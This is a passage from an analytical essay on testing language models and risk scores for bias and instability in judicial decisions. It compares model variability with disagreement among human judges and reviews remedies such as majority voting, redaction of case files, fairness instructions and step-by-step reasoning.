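The best evidence that noise affects the number of detected biases comes from 12 models that Hu and colleagues tested at both temperatures. The table shows their averages.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change rate | 23% | 68% |
| Biased factors | 26 | 15 |
| Factors with unequal errors | 23 | 12 |
| Mean absolute error | 65 months | 64 months |

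Phi 4 had 39 biased factors at temperature 0, the most of any model, but only 12 at temperature 1. LFM 40B had 12 at temperature 0 and 13 at temperature 1. A court comparing the two models would think Phi 4 far more biased at temperature 0, but about as biased as LFM 40B at temperature 1. The paper's more detailed breakdown gives somewhat higher counts at temperature 1, averaging 17, but the drop from temperature 0 is still large.

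Hu and colleagues interpret this fall in two ways. In their results they write that randomness may mask underlying biases, but in their conclusion they write that it may reduce bias. The difference matters because a court that accepted the second interpretation might raise the model's temperature in the hope of fairer sentences.

A higher temperature could in principle reduce real bias. Suppose a model suggests either 36 or 48 months, and changing one fact raises the probability of 48 months from 49% to 51%. At temperature 0, the suggested sentence rises by 12 months. At temperature 1, the average suggested sentence rises by about a quarter of a month.

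The opposite can also happen. If the probability of 48 months rises from 20% to 40%, the model still suggests 36 months at temperature 0, so the bias does not appear. At temperature 1, the average sentence rises by 2.4 months. Counting significant results cannot show which case is more common. Researchers would have to compare the estimated effects at the two temperatures, along with their margins of error.

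### Does accuracy come at the cost of bias?

Hu and colleagues found that models with higher change rates tended to have fewer biased factors across the 15 models at temperature 0 (p = 0.013).

Noise probably contributes to this correlation of −0.62, but most of it comes from two models, LFM 40B and DeepSeek R1 32B, whose change rates are far higher than the others'. Without them, the correlation shrinks to −0.24, which chance could easily produce among 13 models. The experiment with two temperatures is stronger evidence because it compares each model with itself.

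The correlation of 0.60 between biased factors and factors with unequal errors arises partly because the two measures overlap. Noise probably also strengthens the correlation by hiding bias and unequal errors at the same time. When the temperature rose, the number of factors with unequal errors fell by half, and the number of biased factors fell by about two fifths.

In the 2026 conference version, Hu and colleagues still write that more accurate predictions "exacerbate biases", which they had earlier attributed to models learning from biased courts. A simpler explanation would be that noise hides bias and makes predictions less accurate, so noisier models are less accurate but look fairer. LFM 40B fits this explanation, as it has the highest change rate, the largest error and the fewest biased factors.

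Other results contradict the simpler explanation. R1 had the second-highest change rate but the smallest error, and the average error hardly changed when the temperature rose. This may be because most of the error is systematic. If a court gave 24 months and a model usually suggests 84, the error is usually 60 months. Noise that changes the suggestion to 72 on one run and 96 on the next produces errors of 48 and 72 months, which still average 60.

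The change rate does not explain the link between accuracy and bias either. Among the 13 models with change rates below 22%, the correlation between average error and the number of biased factors is −0.65, close to the −0.70 for all 15. Without Phi 4, however, the correlation weakens to −0.46 and is no longer statistically significant.

Noise could still be responsible, because the change rate doesn't measure how much a sentence changes. Phi 4 and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same change rate, about 17%. Making the defendant a foreigner increased Phi 4's average error by 1.3 months (p = 0.016) and Llama's by 1.7 months (p = 0.094). Llama's effect is larger but has a weaker p-value because its estimate is nearly twice as uncertain, presumably since its answers change by larger amounts. Phi 4's long list of biases may therefore partly reflect smaller changes in its answers, which make small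 biases easier to detect.

Neither explanation of the link between accuracy and bias is established. A court should not accept a less accurate model on the assumption that it will be fairer.

### An earlier warning from simpler programs

Researchers had already found that randomness can distort fairness tests of much simpler prediction programs. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 programs by the same method on different random samples of the COMPAS data. All 100 predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but they split almost evenly on another, so the prediction for that person depended on which program a court used.

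They measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two programs trained in the same way agree about the same person. If B programs make a prediction, with B₀ of them predicting one outcome and B₁ the other, then:

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

Self-consistency is 1 if all the programs agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. In a test with 101 programs of another type, about half the people in the COMPAS data had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5. The pattern was almost identical across racial groups. But in a standard data set for predicting income, predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women. Comparing average outcomes could miss this form of unequal treatment.

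Individual programs could have very different error rates for different groups. When Cooper and colleagues combined many programs and made no prediction where the programs disagreed too much, most of the apparent unfairness disappeared. On COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points. They also found little evidence of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, which is another reason to doubt that JudiFair's correlation reflects a general rule.

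These results do not refute ProPublica's analysis, which examined ratings from the commercial COMPAS program, not from newly trained programs. The low gaps also exclude people for whom the combined programs made no prediction, which with one method would be almost half of the COMPAS data.

Retraining a program on different data differs from running a finished language model twice. A court using one of Cooper and colleagues' programs would get the same answer every time, and the arbitrariness would lie in which program it had bought. But the statistical problem is similar, because in both cases a single draw is a poor guide to the average. Cooper and colleagues' experiments suggest that studying one or a few programs can make a method look biased when it is nearly fair on average, whereas in JudiFair noise can make a biased model look fair.

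### A better test

Running each version of a case several times would make JudiFair's estimates more precise and reveal the noise floor. The gain in precision depends on where the variation comes from:

standard error = √[(τ² + 2σ²/R) / n]

Here n is the number of cases, R is the number of runs of each version, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and τ is the standard deviation of the changed fact's real effect across cases. More runs reduce only the part due to σ.

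In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 0.6 and 1,100 pairs, suppose that τ is 0.2 and the rest of the variation is run-to-run noise. Five runs of each version would raise t from 1.1 to about 2.1. Spending the same money on one run each of 5,500 different cases would raise it to about 2.5. New cases are therefore better for estimating average bias, and the collection behind JudiFair has plenty, with 15,919 documents.

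Repeated runs are still needed to measure the noise floor and to find which individual cases randomness affects. A practical compromise would be to run every case once and then repeat a random sample of perhaps 100 cases ten times, in both versions. The sample should not be much smaller, because estimates from few cases can be unreliable. Bellibatlu and colleagues first used four invented patients and got a noise floor of 13.6%, well above the 8.7% they later found with 16.

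A third set of pairs should differ only in something with no social meaning, such as the hobbies that Vohra and Ravikiran varied.

Varying the wording of the prompt also helps, because averaging over several phrasings keeps the effect of any one wording from being mistaken for bias. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* collected 30 answers for each version of an emergency call in each language, using several phrasings and running each one three times. The runs should use the same model, temperature and provider as the court will, since a noise floor measured under one set-up may not apply to another.

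Researchers should report the size of each effect with a confidence interval instead of just counting significant results. Suppose a court decides in advance that it will not tolerate an average difference of more than one month between men and women. Three models might give these results:

| Model | Estimated difference | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 months | 1.4 to 2.6 | Bias above the limit |
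| B | 0.2 months | −0.3 to 0.7 | Any bias is within the limit |
| C | 0.2 months | −3.0 to 3.4 | The test cannot tell |

Counting significant results would put models B and C in the same category, although C could have a larger bias than A.

Young and Matthews applied this approach in their test of pain treatment. They used the same random seed for both patients in each pair, so that chance would affect both answers as similarly as possible, and they measured the noise floor. This let them conclude that pain ratings differed between groups by less than one point on a ten-point scale. For decisions about strong opioids, their first experiment could not rule out gaps of around 20 percentage points. They therefore describe the opioid result as no detected difference, not as proof that none exists.

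Some models are too unstable to test for bias. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) first repeated identical cases and found that one small medical model gave fully consistent predictions only 3.7% of the time. The study left that model out of the bias analysis because its random variation could have been mistaken for a response to the patient's characteristics. That is sensible in research, but a court should count such a model as having failed, since a defendant's sentence would depend on which run the judge saw.

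## Human judges as the comparison and as users of the model's answer

A court that rejects a model for being unstable relies on judges alone, but judges do not always treat legally equivalent cases alike either. Whether a model would make a court more or less fair depends on how consistent and unbiased the judges already are, and on what they do with the model's advice.

### How much judges disagree

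In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 US federal judges the same reports on 20 defendants and asked for a sentence in each case. For one extortionist, the sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. For a heroin dealer, they ranged from one year to ten. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether to send the defendant to prison at all.

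Real caseloads show similar differences. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami won 88% of the time before one immigration judge and 5% before another in the same building. Unlike Partridge and Eldridge's judges, these two decided different people's cases, but differences between the cases are very unlikely to explain an 83-percentage-point gap.

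*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) uses a newer method to look for disagreement among judges in their past decisions. It fits simple prediction programs to each judge's decisions and tests them on other judges' cases. Programs fitted to Judge 16's decisions performed differently on the cases of Judges 1 and 8, which suggests that those two judges follow different rules.

All these studies compare one judge with another. A language model's instability is more like one judge giving two answers to the same file on different days, and none of the studies measured that. The closest equivalent of Partridge and Eldridge's experiment would be to give one file to 50 different models.

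*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the sentences that 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in the same two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers conclude that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

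That conclusion needs caution, because a model can pass this test simply by being consistent. If five judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, the average is 6 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always gives 8 years differs by only 2 years, so it counts as more accurate than the judges even though it gives every defendant two years more than the benchmark. Any fixed sentence between 3.6 and 8.4 years would also count as more accurate.

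### Precedent and sympathy in a war crimes appeal

Disagreement among judges matters more if it comes partly from factors outside the law. Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, tested whether such factors contribute. They had 32 US federal judges each spend 55 minutes on a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The study varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically, which had no bearing on the legal question.

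The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the portrayal of the defendant did. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o and found the opposite pattern. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the portrayal of the defendant did not. Law students had responded much as the model did.

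The result for the judges is less certain than the contrast suggests. Each comparison split the 32 judges into two groups of about 16. If roughly half of each group upheld the lower court, the difference between the groups would have a 95% margin of error of about 35 percentage points, so the judges could have given the precedent considerable weight without the experiment detecting it. The estimated effect of sympathy must have been very large to be detected, and small experiments tend to overestimate the effects they detect.

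A larger experiment with judges did not find the same effect. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy for a party affected the decision. Sympathy may matter more in a war crimes case than in a car accident case, or the earlier result may have been partly due to chance.

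Sympathetic details can also sway language models. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested models for the virtuous victim effect, a tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them, and found a stronger effect in models than in people. The prestige of someone's occupation swayed the models less than it sways people, but the results varied considerably between models and between runs. GPT-4o's indifference to one war crimes defendant is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat the victim in an assault case.

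### Which state's law applies

In Klerman and Spamann's accident case, the judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Some US states use a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others use a flexible standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Each judge had to follow either the rule or the standard.

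In a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the task to newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, whereas the judges did so 52% of the time. With only two possible answers, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 95% margin of error for 61 judges is about 13 points, so this result does not show that the judges did better than chance.

But the judges were probably not guessing. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law matters less than we thought*, report that judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident, as the older rule requires. A judge who follows that rule out of habit will be wrong whenever the standard requires the other state's law. The paper also reports some tendency to favour the plaintiff under both the rule and the standard.

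Posner and Saran also acknowledge that judges who depart from their "correct" answer under the flexible standard may be legitimately using the discretion that the standard gives them. This objection is much weaker for the fixed rule, under which the place of the accident determines the answer. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

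The task also favoured the models. Judges usually have clerks to research such technical questions, and more than 50 minutes to think about them. Klerman and Spamann's paper was public by 2022, so GPT-5's training data may have included the experiment.

A perfect score on one narrow question doesn't establish that a model can decide whole cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the exam for members of the Polish tribunal that hears disputes over public contracts. All three did well enough on the multiple-choice questions about the law, but none passed the second part, which required a written judgment in a practical case. Their weaknesses included wrong citations of the law and poor argument. These models are older than GPT-5, but the difference between their results on the two parts is a reason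 not to generalise from questions with two possible answers.

### When a judge departs from the rule

Posner and Saran argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have a bad result, and that this apparent weakness is a strength. They do not conclude that GPT-4o is the better judge, because it decided much as the students did. If experienced judges are better at judging than students, a model that decides like a student is probably worse than a judge.

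Claude drafted the summary *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, and Posner and Saran lightly edited it. The draft suggests using AI where strict application of a rule is desirable and emotion might cloud judgment. The two professors added in brackets that they doubt there are many such cases.

Posner developed the argument in an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School reported in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Models learn from published opinions, which give the official justification for a decision. The judge's real motives may include a sense of fairness that the judge never writes down. A model would then learn to reproduce the justification without that sense of fairness.

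The legal scholars Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that applying a legal term always involves a value judgment. Deciding whether a driver took "reasonable" care, for example, requires a view about how much care people owe one another. If so, a model's answer also depends on a value judgment, even when the model seems to apply the law mechanically and no one chose that judgment.

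The obvious objection is that the same freedom lets in bias. In the war crimes appeal, the judges were responding to a portrayal they were legally required to ignore. Two defendants with the same legal argument could get different results because one seemed more likeable, and people may sympathise more easily with defendants who resemble them. A *Washington Post* column, which the law school excerpted in *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, said the result shows either the fallibility of human judges or their wisdom.

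The comparison with students is inconclusive because judges may be better than students at managing trials and assessing witnesses but no better at ignoring a defendant's personality. The experiment also did not independently measure whether the judges' departures from precedent led to more just results.

Researchers could test the two interpretations by giving judges a case in which the strict rule would cause serious hardship and varying the ethnicity of the person who would suffer it. A judge concerned about hardship should depart from the rule equally often for every group. If departures mostly helped one group, bias would be the better explanation.

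Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, examined conflicts between legal rules and just results. In six experiments, they collected about 50,000 decisions from ordinary people, legal professionals including judges, and three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The humans balanced the rule against the justice of the result. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide according to justice.

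A single instruction in the prompt could therefore determine how a model treats hardship in every case. A judge can weigh the two considerations afresh each time, but the prompt's writer would have made the choice in advance. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people. Posner and Saran had no success with similar prompts.

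The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Katz and Zamir regard that as generally a virtue, but one with shortcomings.

### One lean in every court

When many courts use the same model, its bias affects everyone in the same direction, whereas the biases of individual judges can partly cancel out across a court system.

Suppose 100 judges each sentence 100 defendants who come from another town. Half of the judges add six months because they distrust outsiders, and the other half take six months off because they pity them. Every defendant gets the wrong sentence, but the errors cancel out, so outsiders as a group serve the correct total time. The courts then replace the judges' estimates with those of a model that adds two months to every outsider's sentence. Each individual error shrinks from six months to two, but the 10,000 outsiders now serve 20,000 extra months in total.

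Common measures of accuracy would favour the model. One of them, the mean squared error, has two parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

The judges have an average error of 0 and a variance of 36, so their mean squared error is 36. The model has an average error of 2 months and a variance of 0, so its mean squared error is 4. By this measure the model is nine times better, even though it has introduced a bias against outsiders that the court system as a whole did not have.

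This example favors the judges because it assumes that their biases cancel out. Hou and Truex found that minority defendants received longer sentences in Chinese drug cases, which suggests that many judges can share a bias. If they do, a model with a smaller bias in the same direction would improve matters for everyone.

Variation between judges also helps to expose unfairness. When one judge grants asylum to 88% of Colombians and another to 5%, lawyers notice and can complain. If both judges used the same model, their rates might be similar and equally wrong, and lawyers would have no contrasting rate nearby to alert them. An appeal would offer less protection if the higher court consulted the same model.

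Bias in one model is easier to measure than bias in hundreds of judges, because researchers can run thousands of counterfactual pairs through the model. The developer can then correct the model for every court at once, although a careless update could spread a new bias just as quickly. These issues already matter in China, where dozens of cities are due to adopt Shenzhen's system.

### What judges did with a risk score

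In most courts, a judge who receives advice from software still makes the decision, so the effect of a biased recommendation depends on whether the judge follows it. The best field evidence on how judges use such advice comes from risk scores, which are much simpler than language models.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues report what they believe was the first randomised trial of risk scores in real courts. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides shortly after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment gives separate scores for the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history, but not race or gender. A formula then combines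 the scores with other information and recommends either signature release or cash bail.

Court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. Because clerks assigned the numbers in sequence, it was effectively random whether the judge saw the scores. The preliminary data cover 1,891 people.

The table, calculated from the trial's published counts, shows how often the judge released people on a signature.

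| Arrested people | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| All | 705 of 943 (74.8%) | 705 of 948 (74.4%) |
| Women | 155 of 196 (79.1%) | 171 of 204 (83.8%) |
| Men | 550 of 747 (73.6%) | 534 of 744 (71.8%) |
| White men | 289 of 381 (75.9%) | 276 of 376 (73.4%) |
| Non-white men | 261 of 366 (71.3%) | 258 of 368 (70.1%) |

Showing the score made almost no difference overall, but the gap between women and men grew from 5.5 to 12.0 percentage points. The gap between white and non-white men hardly changed. In these raw counts, chance would widen or narrow the gender gap by at least this much about 14% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

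Imai and colleagues also compared men and women who would have behaved the same way after release. Nobody can observe how a jailed person would have behaved if released, so they estimated this from the person's record. They found that the score tended to make the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards riskier men. For violent crime, the increase in the gender gap was statistically significant among people who were not classed as safe. But only 109 people in the trial committed a new violent crime, so this result depends heavily on the statistical model.

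The score may also have led to harsher decisions for people aged 29 to 35 and more lenient ones for those aged 46 or over. These effects were small, and with so many subgroups, some would appear by chance.

### Overrides

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses the trial and publishes counts that suggest the tiny overall effect has an explanation other than the judge ignoring the recommendations. The table shows how often the judge required cash bail under each of the formula's recommendations.

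| Recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signature | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |

When the judge saw the recommendation, the rate at which the judge disagreed with it fell from 30.1% to 24.5%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Some people had to pay bail who otherwise would not have, and others avoided it, so the total number who had to pay barely changed.

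The judge still overrode many of the recommendations, mostly in favour of leniency, rejecting 48% of those for cash bail but only 11% of those for release. If the formula had been too harsh on some group, the bias would therefore have fully affected only some of its members. The judge would have been less likely to override a bias towards leniency.

It is harder to establish whether the recommendations improved the decisions. If a judge requires bail, nobody learns whether the person would have returned to court without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

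Randomisation offers a way around it. There are two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then misses court, and requiring bail from someone who would have returned anyway. Researchers can count the first directly. They cannot count the second, but chance divided the cases, so both halves should contain about the same share of people who would have returned. If the judge releases fewer of them in one half, the judge must have required bail from more of them. This gives:

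change in the error rate = (A₁ − A₀) + (B₀ − B₁)

Here A is the share of all people who were released on a signature and missed court, and B is the share who were released and returned. The subscript is 1 if the judge saw the score and 0 if not. The trial's counts give A₁ = 221/948, A₀ = 218/943, B₀ = 487/943 and B₁ = 484/948. The error rate therefore rose by about 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

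The researchers also calculated that the formula, deciding alone, would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and violent crime, especially by requiring bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. They evaluated a language model as a replacement for the judge too, and it also performed worse, although models have improved a great deal since that 2024 analysis.

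These comparisons give both kinds of mistake equal weight. A county that considered a new crime much worse than unnecessary bail might prefer the formula. Imai and colleagues found that the formula's severity makes sense only if a new crime is considered sufficiently harmful.

Judges elsewhere have not always overridden so well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) gives a framework that helps explain such differences. An override can improve a decision when the judge knows something relevant that the score leaves out, such as an expression of remorse, but it usually makes the decision worse when the judge is responding to fatigue or a defendant's manner.

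Overrides can also favour particular groups. Albright (2019) found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a moderate-risk defendant who was Black than for a similar white defendant. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges gave young defendants shorter sentences despite their high risk scores. The racial disparity in Kentucky is a clear fault because race cannot be a lawful reason for leniency, but the leniency in Virginia may not be a fault, since youth can be a lawful reason.

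Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research from 2010 to 2025 and concluded that decision-support tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often overrode the tools, and there is little evidence on when overriding them helped.

### From a score to a written draft

A language model's advice might influence judges more than a risk score does. The Dane County judge received a few numbers and a recommendation, and could see which facts had produced them. A language model can write several pages of reasons specific to the case. A judge may be persuaded by those reasons, or may find a mistake in them and distrust the rest. The judge also cannot easily tell from the text which facts the model omitted.

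How judges use the model also matters. Of the 112 federal judges who responded to the Northwestern survey, 30% reported using AI for legal research, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026). A judge who asks for a list of precedents gets no recommended outcome, but the choice of precedents may still favour one side.

The Dane County design would suit a trial of language models. A court could have a model draft a recommendation in every case, show it to the judge only in even-numbered cases, and compare the results for different groups. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a second randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in Utah, where the researchers recorded all the information available to the judges. With similar records from a trial of language models, researchers could examine which facts in the file led judges to reject a draft.

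A similar trial of sentencing could not count mistakes this way, because no later event reveals the right length for a prison term. It could still measure whether the drafts widened or narrowed the gap between groups. Judges might apply what they learned from the drafts to the odd-numbered cases. That would make the two halves more alike and hide part of the effect, so a larger trial might randomly assign whole courts instead.

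## Methods for reducing inconsistency and bias

A trial like this could show that a tool's drafts widen the gap between groups, but not how to narrow it. Most known remedies address one fault at a time, and some make another worse.

### Voting over several runs

The simplest way to reduce instability is to run the model several times on the same file and use the most common answer. *Rating Roulette* (2025), which tested models as graders of text, found that the consensus of three runs matched human ratings better than a single run. Switching off random sampling also made the grades repeatable, but somewhat less accurate.

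A vote strengthens whatever preference the model already has, including an unfair one. Suppose a model upholds the claims of people born in the city in 60% of runs, and legally equivalent claims by people born elsewhere in 40%. If p is the chance that a single run upholds a claim, the chance that a majority of 21 runs does so is:

P = Σ (from k = 11 to 21) C(21, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(21 − k)

The result is about 83% for people born in the city and 17% for people born elsewhere, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 65. Results are more stable for two people born in the city with the same case, who now get opposite results 29% of the time instead of 48%. But if one of the two was born elsewhere, they get opposite results 71% of the time, up from 52%.

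Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can narrow the gap between groups as well as widen it. If two groups' claims succeeded in 80% and 70% of single runs, a majority vote over 21 runs would raise those rates to nearly 100% and about 97%. The risk of widening the gap is greatest when a model accepts one group's claims in most runs and rejects the other's in most runs. For prison terms, a court can average the runs instead of voting, which reduces instability but does not change the average difference between groups.

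Adding different models to the vote helps less than their number suggests, because they make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models. If n models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the models provide roughly as much information as this many independent ones:

independent equivalents = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

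For ten models, this gives 10/2.89, or about 3.5. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that the number of models in a jury mattered less than how much their errors overlapped.

In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) tested majority voting on two tasks outside the law and on predicting whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend. A small Llama model answered each question 32 times, and the most common answer was used. This sometimes produced larger gaps in error rates between groups than using a single answer, most clearly in moderating online comments about religion.

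The researchers then trained a second model to score the fairness of each answer's reasoning, and gave fairer answers more weight in the vote:

weight ∝ e^(fairness score / τ)

Weighted voting, which gives more weight to answers with higher-scoring reasoning, reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants by 25% to 75% without reducing accuracy. In one example, an answer called a 21-year-old defendant high-risk partly because he was Black, and its reasoning scored 0.70. Another answer relied on his lack of previous charges and scored 0.93. With τ set to 0.2, the second answer counted about three times as much as the first. The scoring model is fallible, however, and in one case it gave a slightly higher score to reasoning that relied on the defendant's race than to reasoning that mentioned race but based the decision on other grounds.

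### Removing facts from the file

A model cannot respond directly to a fact that is missing from its input. If two case files differ only in the defendant's stated ethnicity and a clerk deletes it from both, any remaining difference between the model's answers is instability.

California applies the same idea to human prosecutors. A state law passed in 2022 requires them to make an initial charging decision from a police report that omits race, ethnicity, names and skin colour. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, evaluated bc2, an open-source tool they developed for race-blind charging. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The software converts a report to text, then uses GPT-4.1 to find the narrative passages and then replace the banned details with placeholders such as "Victim 3". It rejects any output that changes too much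 of the other text.

In 1,067 police reports from 88 jurisdictions, 98.2% of the narratives contained at least one legally banned detail before redaction, and 3.3% did afterward. The measure is strict because one missed name in a 10,000-word narrative counts as a failure. GPT-5.5 searched for missed details, and the researchers corrected its count using a sample of human checks. Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7% of their own cases, perhaps because staff overlook some missed details.

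Even a perfectly redacted report may contain clues to the suspect's race, such as their neighbourhood, car or employer, or a quote from someone speaking a dialect. To measure how much these details reveal, the researchers had another model, Grok 4.3, rate how strongly each kind of detail suggested that the arrested person was not white. They then used the ratings to predict the recorded race in 1,445 reports. The table shows the chance that the prediction ranks a report about a non-white person as more likely to be about a non-white person than a report about a white person from the same county. Guessing would give 0.5.

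| Information available | Chance of correct ranking | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 0.821 | 0.722 to 0.866 |
| What remains after the redactions California requires | 0.702 | 0.659 to 0.726 |
| What remains after bc2 also removes locations and more physical details | 0.627 | 0.579 to 0.664 |
| County, alleged offence and basic features of the report | 0.529 | 0.501 to 0.587 |

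A prosecutor always knows the county and the alleged offence, so 0.529 is the practical minimum. Redaction under the state's rules leaves the value 0.173 above that minimum, and bc2's extra redactions remove 0.075 of that excess, or about 43%. These figures assume that the software misses nothing. They may also overstate the remaining clues, because Grok seems to have rated the unredacted reports, and a stated race could have influenced its ratings of clothing or speech.

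Removing every clue to race would damage the file, because some clues, such as a victim's exact words, may be evidence. Walia and colleagues also warn that a prosecutor who cannot see race may assume that every defendant belongs to the most common group among local defendants. Their evaluation does not show whether charging decisions became fairer, but they have recently finished a randomised trial on that question.

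### Telling the model to ignore a fact

Telling a model to ignore race is much easier than writing a redaction program, but it works less well. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested such instructions on 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model decided each case both with and without the person's race and gender, and the decision without them gave a truly blind answer for comparison.

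Telling the models not to discriminate, or to ignore race and gender, reduced the differences between groups but did not eliminate them. It also moved the answers further from those the models gave when race and gender were left out of the prompt. Stating race and gender typically raised or lowered GPT-4.1's odds of answering "yes" by a factor of about 47. The factor was about 128 when the prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, and over 10,000 when it asked what the model would have decided without the information.

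This is partly because the models became more likely to answer "yes" for everyone when told to ignore race and gender. An instruction can therefore make a model treat groups more equally while also changing its decisions for all of them. In a criminal court, that could mean longer or shorter sentences for every defendant.

The researchers also let the models send a redacted version of the case to a fresh copy of themselves. GPT-4.1 did so in only 24% to 35% of cases when told to ignore the information or imagine not knowing it, and some of its redacted versions still contained "he" or "she". Courts would therefore do better to redact case files themselves.

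*RupeeBias* (2026) tested economic advice in India and found that a fairness instruction usually reduced bias but increased it in some models, including GLM 5.1. It did not use court cases. The closest legal evidence comes from Hall and colleagues, whose tests included the COMPAS data. Their fairness prompt narrowed the gaps between groups in some tasks but substantially reduced accuracy.

### Step-by-step reasoning

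*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning before answering makes a model fairer, using the COMPAS data. Three models predicted whether each defendant would reoffend, once with the defendant's race given as white and once as non-white. The table shows how often the two predictions differed.

| Model | Pairs | Differed without reasoning | Differed with reasoning |
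|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 5,000 | 145 (2.9%) | 346 (6.9%) |
| QwQ-32B | 5,000 | 15 (0.3%) | 351 (7.0%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1,430 | 4 (0.3%) | 179 (12.5%) |

Reasoning raised the change rate for all three models but did not consistently raise bias. Across these and two financial data sets, the gap between the groups' average predictions changed by at most 3.5 percentage points, and it rose about as often as it fell.

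Pan and colleagues rule out random sampling as the cause because the models ran at temperature 0. But reasoning can magnify the effect of any small change in the prompt, and the study had no control that changed only a trivial detail, so it is unclear how much of the increase was related to race.

In non-legal tasks, reasoning often makes models' judgments more consistent. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models comparing chatbot answers were more consistent when they used reasoning, for every kind of bias it tested. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the reasoning mostly made such comparisons less consistent, although a few strong models stayed as consistent or improved on harder questions.

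Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied a different fault, a bias towards guilty verdicts. The facts in a criminal judgment usually follow the prosecution's account, and models tend to accept them. Jeong and Lee had models work through the stages a Korean or German court would use: whether the act meets the definition of the offence, whether it was justified, for example by self-defence, and whether the person is responsible. With a small Qwen model and partly invented Chinese cases, combining this structure with a breakdown of the facts raised the share of innocent defendants wrongly convicted from 30% to 53% and reduced the share of guilty defendants wrongly acquitted from 70% to 4%.

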